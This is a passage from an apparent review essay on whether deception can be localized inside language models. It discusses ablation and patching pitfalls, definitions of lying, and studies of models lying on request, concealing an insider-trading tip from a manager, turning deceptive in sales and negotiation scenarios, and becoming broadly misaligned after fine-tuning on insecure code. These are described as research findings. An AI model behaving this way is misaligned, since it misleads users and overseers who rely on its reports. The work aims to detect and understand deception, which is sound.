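The obvious remedy is to remove parts in combination. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and finding a backup like C requires testing triples. Researchers can test every combination only for a small group of heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) did this for the 14 most influential heads on the indirect-object task, patching all 16,384 subsets in GPT-2 small and in five models that differ only in their random starting point. However, if researchers choose the group by testing heads one at a time, they may leave out the heads that have backups.

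Larger ablations also put the network in a less normal state. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing outputs with zero, which disturbs the size of the stream most, and suggest holding the divisor fixed. The result can depend on the choice of replacement. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions than giving the same neurons values from other inputs.

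Holding later components at their ordinary values prevents them from compensating, which gives a clearer picture of the ordinary run but can't reveal backups. A researcher who wants to know both how a network produces a behaviour and whether deleting some parts would stop it needs to run one experiment with later components held fixed and another with them free to respond.

More varied inputs can expose parts that a narrow set of prompts leaves inactive, and they also test whether an explanation predicts anything new. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if a model finds the right name by ruling out repeated ones, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, Mary, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John did not have this effect.

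The prediction was correct, but in the new sentences the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account didn't cover. Wider testing can keep revealing such omissions, but it can't show when all of them have been found.

### Waking a dormant pathway

An intervention can also make a part seem responsible for work it doesn't ordinarily do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

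h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, since nothing reads it. h₂ is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the number. Now patch along the direction that points equally towards h₁ and h₂, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

1. The units are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second.
2. Patching along this direction has to raise h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5, and it must change both units equally, so it adds 2 to each.
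3. The units are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output changes as if the direction carried x, but the difference between the runs came from h₁ and reached the output through h₂, by a route the network never uses. Craver's matching condition requires ordinary levels of activity, but a researcher who checked only the patched direction would miss the problem, because that direction has its ordinary value for x = 5 and the abnormal value is in h₂.

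Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched automatically for directions that represent whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence, once in the residual stream and once in an MLP block that seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task. In the table, a 100 per cent reduction would leave the two names tied on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in the margin | Wrong name preferred |
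|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The block has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on them. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine. (They counted a dimension of the stream as disconnected if the three name mover heads do not use it to direct their attention.)

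They also found dormant pathways for facts. These pathways may explain why Hase and colleagues could overwrite a fact in layers where tracing had not located it.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, and they consider the results ordinary facts about how networks represent things.

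They argue that even h₃, which everyone agrees is genuine, would fail the test for disconnected parts. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected too, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove that part and patch along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure depends on the direction's length. The remaining part of the direction is shorter than length 1, and Wu and colleagues patch along it without rescaling it. Scaling it back to length 1, as the standard patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after scaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. Without scaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than h₃. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters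 more.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

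*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) returns to the dispute and compares the effect of patching along each direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Even in the residual stream, patching along the direction has a larger effect than patching the entire stream, so the search may have exaggerated the effect of a genuine direction too. Limiting the size of a patch wouldn't prevent this, because patching along a direction never changes the activations more than patching all of them does.

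Both sides could accept that patching the MLP direction changes the model's behaviour. But the −8 per cent result for the whole block is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use that direction.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues ask whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is trained to compute XOR, so its output should be on when exactly one input is on. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

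The team searched for explanations in two orders, the first of which starts with the circuit. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. They found about 536 labelings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

For the second order, which starts with an algorithm, the team wrote down two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested the candidates with the swaps used in causal abstraction. Both formulas got perfect scores, and the search found 159 ways to match them to neurons.

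One neuron can support several labels. Suppose its activation is the number of its two inputs that are on. A researcher who counts activations of 1 and 2 as "on" will call it an OR gate, while one who counts only 2 will call it an AND gate. They must then label later neurons differently too. In one of the team's networks, the same neuron could be labelled as either of two gates for this reason.

The totals probably overstate the disagreement. In that network, two of the formulas that passed were "either input, but not both" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1. Some matches differ only because two neurons compute the same gate, as A and B do. The team required the 85 circuits to be faithful but didn't require them to be complete, and a completeness test would reject any that left out a working duplicate. The team also allowed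 only on/off gates, which excludes the simple description that a neuron counts its inputs. Stricter standards would leave fewer rivals, though nobody has shown that they would leave just one.

Larger networks had more rival explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

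*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives little evidence about larger networks, but later papers give more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits it found had different components but could replace one another, so they may all be partial descriptions of one redundant mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in defensible ways and found circuits that could not replace one another. This result is more worrying because those circuits may reflect the analyst's choices as much as the network.

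The number of rival explanations also seems to depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

Two heads can both contribute to a behaviour, so finding a rival circuit need not undermine the claim that one of them contributes. But when rival circuits exist, deleting only the one that a search found can't be relied on to remove the behaviour.

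### Maps that can fit anything

Causal abstraction compares a network with a proposed algorithm by making the same swaps in both. This requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, although the definition doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can take any form, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

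Suppose a network adds a, b and c by computing a + b first, and someone claims that it computes b + c first. Different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough map between activations and the claimed variables can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from its activations and returning the value of b + c. When a test swaps in a different value of b + c, the map can convert it into activations that make the rest of the network produce the answer the claim predicts. The claim then passes every test, even though the map, not the network, supplies b + c.

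The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks as maps and tested them on new examples of the indirect-object task. The maps scored 100 per cent on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a trained model, and their scores rose during the model's training.

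Restricting researchers to linear maps prevents this failure but leaves other problems. Some networks appear to store information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP block was linear, so the restriction doesn't rule out dormant pathways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Researchers who train probes debated the same question years earlier and never settled it.

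As an easy precaution, researchers can run the same search on a network with random weights. If the map scores as well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced. A map that passes this check could still rely on a dormant pathway, so researchers should also patch the whole component and see whether the effect remains.

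## Is deception the kind of behaviour that could have its own part?

If a model has no part responsible for deception, better experiments won't find one. Saha and colleagues could separate two tasks in a trained network when the tasks had little in common, but not when they shared most of their computation. So before searching a model for deception, it makes sense to ask what deception requires and how much of it is shared with other behaviours.

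Subject-verb agreement is a good candidate for localization because anyone can tell from the text alone whether the verb is right, the cases resemble one another, and few other tasks depend on whether the subject is plural. Deception looks less promising in all three respects.

### Lying, deceiving and misleading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted definition of lying, which has four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

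People can lie without deceiving anyone. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his interrogators that the comrade is in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. People can also deceive without lying. Suppose Mary saw her former boyfriend last night. When John asks whether she has seen him this week, she truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, which leads John to believe that she hasn't.

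Philosophers also disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. A guilty witness may say "I did not do it" in a courtroom where everyone knows he did, without expecting anyone to believe him. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, thinks that all reasonable definitions of lying require the liar to make a statement he or she doesn't believe.

Other definitions are based on what the behaviour does rather than on intention. One, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines deception as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Park and colleagues define AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, a definition that poker programs met long before language models existed.

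A functional definition of deception is enough for deciding which products are dangerous. But Williams and colleagues point out that people who hope to detect deception from a model's internal states are assuming a richer definition, in which those states help to determine whether the model is deceiving anyone. If deception is only persistent misleading output, a different mechanism may produce that output each time.

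### Could a model have beliefs to contradict?

The traditional definitions apply only to something with beliefs and intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have either. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list what a representation inside a model would have to do to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree:

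- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, what a researcher reads from the representation is mostly true.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent. If "Paris is in France" comes out as true, "Paris is not in France" should come out as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works for geography, arithmetic and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output. If a researcher pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

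High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe is detecting truth. An earlier team had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, with impressive accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had probably picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Another study found that the direction for truth differed between plain and negated sentences about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

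Even a perfect belief representation would not be a part specific to deception. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a model that is trying to deceive as much as one trying to tell the truth. A lie detector could still work without a deception part, by comparing the belief with what the model writes and flagging any mismatch, but it would also flag the false sentences in a short story.

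### What a deceiver has to work out

Take a customer-service model that hides a refund from a customer who is entitled to one. If it does this in the full sense of the traditional definition, it has to do four things:

1. Hold the truth: the shop gives refunds within 30 days, and this customer is within the limit.
2. Model what the recipient knows: the customer hasn't read the policy.
3. Have a reason to mislead: its instructions are to keep refunds low.
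4. Choose a statement: "This item isn't eligible", or something true but misleading, such as "Many sale items are final".

Honest tasks and fiction need most of these as well.

| Task | Holds the truth | Models what someone else knows | Has a reason to mislead | Chooses a false or misleading statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting a student's mistake | Yes | Yes | No | No |
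| Writing the wrong options for a multiple-choice test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing a swindler's lines in a novel | Yes | Yes, for the victim | Only the swindler does | Yes |

Writing a swindler's dialogue in a novel comes closest to real deception. To write it well, the model has to work out what the victim believes, what the swindler wants and which lie would succeed. The novelist isn't lying, because readers aren't meant to take the lines as true. For the model, writing this dialogue and lying may differ in only one piece of information, whether the reader will take the sentence as a real claim.

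A model can produce some misleading output without doing any of these things. If its training data always paired refund requests with "We don't offer refunds", it could write that sentence without consulting the policy or considering what the customer knows. It would satisfy a functional definition of deception, but its mechanism would have little in common with that of a model that did all four things.

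### Three ways deception could relate to the parts of a network

A model might have a part that it uses only for deceiving, or it might deceive by combining parts that it also uses for honest work. Alternatively, whether its behaviour counts as deception might depend on facts outside the network, so that the same internal process is deceptive in one case and not in another. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of damage from ablation.

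| If deception depends on | What ablation should do to deception | What it should do to honest tasks and fiction |
|---|---|---|
| A part of its own | Reduce it on every topic and for every motive | Nothing |
| Shared parts in a special combination | Reduce it, whichever of the necessary parts the researcher ablates | Impair the tasks that use the same part |
| Facts outside the network | Reduce it only along with harmless cases that involve the same process | Impair those harmless cases |

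These predictions assume that no other component compensates for the loss.

The possibilities of a separate part and of shared parts are less distinct than the table suggests. Let g be 1 when the model has a reason to mislead and r be 1 when the recipient doesn't know the truth, and suppose the model conceals something when

g × r = 1

The value of r is also 1 whenever the model teaches someone something new, so ablating the part that computes r would damage teaching. But the model also has to combine g and r. If a small component does only this, ablating it would stop the concealment and leave teaching intact. That component would be a deception part, though a subsystem explanation citing only it would leave out most of how the model deceives. If g and r are combined only in the final scores, there may be no such component.

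Whether a model successfully deceives someone depends partly on facts outside the model. Suppose a model tells two customers the same falsehood in reply to identical messages, but one customer already knows the truth. The computation is the same both times, but the model deceives only the other customer. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying attempts to deceive, whether or not they succeed.

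*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that calling a behaviour strategic deception requires reasoning about what the model would have done in other situations. If so, a researcher can't tell from a single run whether a behaviour is strategic deception, even with complete access to the activations.

### Three circuits that conceal information

Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each conceal something the model contains. One detects regulators' checks and hides dangerous capabilities, such as writing malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. When a user reports sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, the third withholds diagnostic information and directs them to emergency care.

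A standard search might classify all three as the same deceptive mechanism. Williams and colleagues would remove the circuit that hides capabilities but keep the other two, because users have no right to the addresses and patients are safer in an emergency room. These reasons concern people's interests, their right to know, and the trust between the parties, not facts about the network.

The example is a better argument about which concealment is wrong than about which concealment is deception. A model that writes "I can't share home addresses" causes no false belief, so by the traditional definition it deceives nobody. If it claims not to know the address, it may well deceive the user. The circuit that hides capabilities also contains a detector for regulators' checks, which a researcher could ablate separately. So researchers might be able to tell the three circuits apart inside the network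 after all, though searching for "deception" would be a poor way to do it.

### False answers without deception

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov tests how far deceptive-looking output is evidence of a deceptive mechanism. The paper begins with a program that flips two coins. One determines whether the program trades on inside information, and the other whether it discloses this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program trades and doesn't disclose it, but nothing in the program selects that outcome because it would mislead someone.

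Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that a researcher can make about a language model.

| Mistake | What the researcher observes | What the researcher wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice, or a reason for it | The choice or reason existed before anyone asked |
| Selection misattribution | The model writes a false answer | The model gave that answer a higher score than the true one |
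| Utility misattribution | The model gives a false answer the higher score | It does so because misleading someone brings an advantage |
| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads someone in a new situation | The model developed the strategy independently, without getting it from the prompt or its training data |

The experiments used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a guessing game, the prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When the experimenter later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt itself stated the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

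A researcher who asked several times in the first version of the game would see the answer change and might call the change a lie. Searching the earlier activations for a hidden choice would be pointless, because there was none.

In another experiment, the models read an equipment log and answered a question about it, such as whether a log with seven warnings contained more than five. Models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, often after discarding unlikely ones. The false answer was still available after this step in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of the false answers came when the model had scored the true answer higher. Nothing in the activations before such an answer could distinguish it from a true one, because the difference arose in the random draw.

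### Does it matter what the recipient knows?

The third experiment adapts a well-known test in which a model plays Alpha, an automated stock trader. Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Later a manager, Amy, asks whether Alpha had non-public information before the merger was announced. Before sampling any answer, Shkolnikov measured how the model divided its probability between the concealing answer and the truthful one.

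In some prompts Amy already knew about the tip, so concealing it could not mislead her. With no money at stake, Gemma favoured concealment 33 percentage points more when she didn't know than when she did, and Qwen 13 points more. This is good evidence that what the recipient knows affects the models' choice, as we would expect if they were doing something like deceiving.

The average combines two very different results, though. When "no" was the concealing answer, the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When the question was reversed so that "yes" concealed the tip, the effect was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. A mechanism that determined whether the model would mislead Amy, before the model chose its words, should give similar results for both questions. Perhaps a general habit of answering yes or no interferes. A follow-up experiment did not establish that the models were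 responding to what Amy would come to believe.

The evidence about motive is weaker. Telling Alpha to maximize returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits, but by 3 points even when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing the stated goal, the instruction should have reduced their preference for concealment when it forfeited the profits. However, they often failed questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage of misleading Amy affected their choices.

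Finally, Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip with prompts that also spelled out the tactic of crediting public analysis. Adding the tactic increased concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that these experiments don't show that the model has a deceptive goal of its own. Whether it has one matters less for localization than for deciding whether the model is an agent, because a strategy learned from training data can still depend on particular components.

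Misleading outputs have several sources, which matters when trying to localize deception. Suppose a researcher collects 100 false answers, of which 40 come from random sampling, 30 from miscounting and 30 from sensitivity to what the recipient knows. Ablating the part responsible for that sensitivity would remove at most 30 of them. If it removed all 30, the researcher might call this a partial success, even though it had removed every case of deception in the collection.

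A better starting point would be a narrower phenomenon, such as the change in a model's answer when Amy no longer knows about the tip. The two prompts differ by only a sentence or two, so activation patching can trace which components contribute to the change. A researcher could then test whether those components also affect how much the model explains to a student.

### A broad change with a compact cause

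A behaviour can be broad and still depend heavily on a small part of a model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. Several teams found that compact differences between the original and fine-tuned models were behind this general change.

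At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
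3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, which reduced the misalignment.

The most effective feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their study. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. They suggest that the original training teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. They also cite evidence that refusing requests, another broad behaviour, depends on a low-dimensional subspace of a model's activations.

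Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure before any fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed this shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. But removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the broad behaviour may have disappeared because the model had no narrow behaviour to generalize from.

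Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether attention heads recur too. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on different kinds of bad advice and ranked the heads by how far each moved the original model towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for every copy. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced.

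| Bad advice about | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads are only part of the mechanism, since 11 to 23 per cent of answers remained misaligned. The final test also used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

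### How general is the shared direction?

An earlier study had found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had very similar misalignment directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice raised misaligned answers from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent. Ablating that model's own direction reduced them to 1.30 per cent.

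Li and colleagues also found that the closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Models merely instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the OpenAI result, in which the toxic persona feature was also active in models trained on insecure code. The directions Li and colleagues compared are average differences between misaligned and aligned answers, so they include anything else that differs between those answers. Two such directions can differ even if the same feature contributes to both. The two studies also used different models, and nobody has run both methods on the same one.

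Other work suggests that the change is broader and less stable than the early results implied. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted 7 to 27 per cent of autoencoder features. Most of the features that shifted furthest had no apparent connection with alignment, though features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active in every model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Response length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to remove it almost at once.

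### Why deception may be harder to localize

Researchers who study emergent misalignment can compare two versions of a model that differ only by a short period of training, so whatever causes the new behaviour must lie in that difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they could make this comparison, already knew which behaviour to look for, and could produce it at will. Researchers who study deception usually have no such comparison, because a model that deceives people after ordinary training has no honest version that is otherwise the same.

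Deception also differs in kind from a persona. A persona can affect a whole conversation in much the same way from one sentence to the next, so shifting the model's activations by a constant amount along one direction can imitate it. Deceiving someone means saying different things depending on what is true and what that person knows. A direction might make a model more likely to mislead people, but other parts of the model would still have to compute what to say.

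Of the four sub-tasks, having a reason to mislead seems the most likely to have a compact part, and a little evidence supports this. OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive. The toxic persona feature was more active in one of these models, even though the model scored zero on the main test of misalignment.

But that feature also promotes illegal advice and other bad behaviour that involves no deception, so it isn't specific to deceiving. Deception also doesn't always require a toxic character. In the stock-trading experiment, the model conceals the tip while playing a dutiful employee. Suppressing the toxic persona might prevent some malicious lies but have no effect on that kind of concealment.

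## What experiments on localizing deception have found

Most experiments on deception begin with lies the researcher has asked for, because these are easy to produce and label. Such lies should also be the kind most likely to depend on a small part of the network. More recent studies examine models that mislead without being told to, and test whether the same parts matter for both kinds of deception.

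### Lying on request

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer simple questions with a lie, such as naming a false capital for Australia. The lie seemed to form at the few fixed markers that the chat format inserts between the question and the answer. When the team converted the model's intermediate states at these markers into words, they found candidates such as "Sydney" before the model had written anything.

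They then ablated components at those positions. Ablating MLP blocks in the first half of the network often made the model give the true answer despite the instruction to lie, but it had little effect when the prompt simply asked the question. They also blocked attention between particular positions to trace how information moves. Information about the question's subject and the word "lie" reaches the markers around layers 10 to 12, and the result passes to the last position around layer 13.

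Only a few attention heads mattered much. Huan and colleagues reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes by ablating 12 of the model's 1,024 heads. They chose the heads one at a time, starting with the one whose removal reduced lying most, then adding whichever reduced it most in combination with those already chosen. They used questions that the model normally got wrong less than 10 per cent of the time but answered falsely more than 90 per cent of the time when told to lie.

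This is good evidence that the 12 heads contribute to one-word lies on request. The only evidence that the result extends to longer answers is one example, in which the team ablated 20 heads and the model described Jeff Bezos correctly instead of calling him a line cook from New Orleans. The team also studied a simulated salesperson over three rounds of dialogue, but used steering there instead of ablating heads. Testing heads one at a time can also miss heads that compensate for one another, so some of the other 1,012 may matter too.

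It is also unclear whether these heads are specific to lying. To lie on request, the model has to find the right answer and then give a different one. It takes much the same steps to name an Australian city that isn't the capital, which deceives nobody. Comparing lies with ordinary truthful answers can't separate lying from avoiding a particular answer, because ordinary truthful answers involve neither. If ablating the 12 heads also stopped the model from naming a city that isn't the capital, they would be better described as heads for avoiding a particular answer when told to.

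### A direction that seems to turn around

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Representations in Motion*, working mainly with the same Llama model. At each layer, they computed a direction for truth by taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They did this once with prompts that asked for honesty and once with prompts that told the model to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel after the first few layers, moved apart from about layer 9, and were almost opposite by the late layers. The pattern held for many wordings of the instruction.

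The rotation also appeared in a task unrelated to honesty. When the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, the direction for left and right turned around. So the rotation is not specific to lying, and may occur whenever a model works out one answer and then has to convert it into another.

A simple mechanism could produce the same pattern without rotating anything. Suppose the activations record two things at right angles to each other: whether the statement is true, with strength 1, and which answer the model is about to give, with strength w. When the model is honest, the two agree, so the difference between true and false statements points along (1, w). When it lies, they disagree, and the difference points along (1, −w). The cosine similarity between these directions is

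(1 − w²) / (1 + w²)

Early on, w is 0 and the similarity is 1. When w reaches 1, the directions are perpendicular, and when it reaches 3, the similarity is −0.8. The measured direction appears to reverse, although the direction that encodes what is true has not changed. If this is what happens, a well-chosen probe could still read what the model takes to be true while it lies.

Yang and colleagues also patched average head outputs from lying runs into honest ones. Patching a few heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the model's answers, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Patching the few middle-layer heads also produced the rotation, but the researchers caution that this does not show that rotation causes lying, since the heads could cause both.

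In Craver's terms, this is a stimulation experiment, while Huan and colleagues ran an inhibition experiment on the same model. Both support a contribution claim. Comparing the two lists of heads would be an easy way to check whether the studies located the same mechanism.

### Deception without an instruction

In the stock-trading experiments, the model had a reason to conceal something but no instruction to do so. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used this approach on a much larger scale, with five situations and four open-weight models that reason in text before they act.

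| Situation | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|
| A card game, Bluff | Playing a card that does not match the announced rank |
| Guiding someone through a maze, for a fee per instruction | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
| Advising an investor, for commission | Recommending the product that is worst for the investor and pays the highest commission |
| Selling a used car | Concealing a known defect that the buyer asks about |
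| Negotiating a job offer | Claiming to have a better offer from another employer |

These rules let a program apply the labels without anyone judging the model's intentions, but they also count some mistakes as deception. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a guide that misreads the map counts as deceptive. The deception is also less spontaneous than it sounds, because the maze guide's prompt sets the goal of keeping the other player in the maze longer, and the car seller chooses between two actions, one of which is to conceal the defect.

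Their method looks for the place in the reasoning text where the model turns to deception. They keep the first k sentences of the reasoning, let the model write the rest 50 times, and count how often it ends up deceiving someone:

p(k) = deceptive continuations / 50

A sentence is a turning point if it raises this share by more than 0.3. Suppose a car seller's model conceals the oil leak in 10 of 50 continuations after its third sentence, and in 40 of 50 after its fourth. The share rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the fourth sentence is a turning point.

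People reading the reasoning also noticed the change. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1 per cent of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the turning point, and in 78.7 per cent when it included the turning point.

However, in three of the four models, most deceptive reasoning had no such sentence. The share with one was 58.2 per cent for R1-Distill Qwen-7B, 40.6 per cent for R1-Distill Llama-8B, 26.1 per cent for R1-Distill Qwen-14B and 16.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The share also depended heavily on the situation, and was 81.8 per cent for Qwen-7B in the maze but 2.0 per cent for Qwen-14B in the job negotiation.

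A model can deceive someone without any single sentence being the point where it decided to. This can happen in at least two ways. The prompt may make deception likely from the start, or the probability of deception may rise gradually, for instance from 0.1 to 0.9 in four steps of 0.2, each too small to count as a turning point.

When there is a turning point, the experiment supports a contribution claim about a piece of text, namely that writing the sentence at that point makes deception more likely, given what came before.

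Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to recognize turning points in four situations and tested them on the fifth. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that used only the words of the reasoning scored between 0.47 and 0.54. The best classifiers using the model's attention patterns and activations scored between 0.70 and 0.76, so some changes inside the models are similar across situations.

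But attention patterns also predicted the turning points at which a model became much more likely to be honest, with similar results. Perhaps the classifiers detect that a model is settling on a response, whether honest or deceptive.

### Does patching remove deception or import another sentence?

To find attention heads involved in the turn to deception, Merrill and Srivastava took a sentence where the reasoning turned deceptive and an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They patched head outputs from the honest continuation, token by token, into the run with the deceptive sentence, then measured how probable that sentence still was. Using only the card game, they chose the smallest set of heads they tested that at least halved the sentence's average probability per token. They then tried the same heads in the other situations.

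The table shows how much that probability fell in situations not used to choose the heads. The last two columns are controls, one using patched activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated reasoning and the other patching random heads.

| Model | Heads patched | Honest continuation | Unrelated deceptive sentences | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
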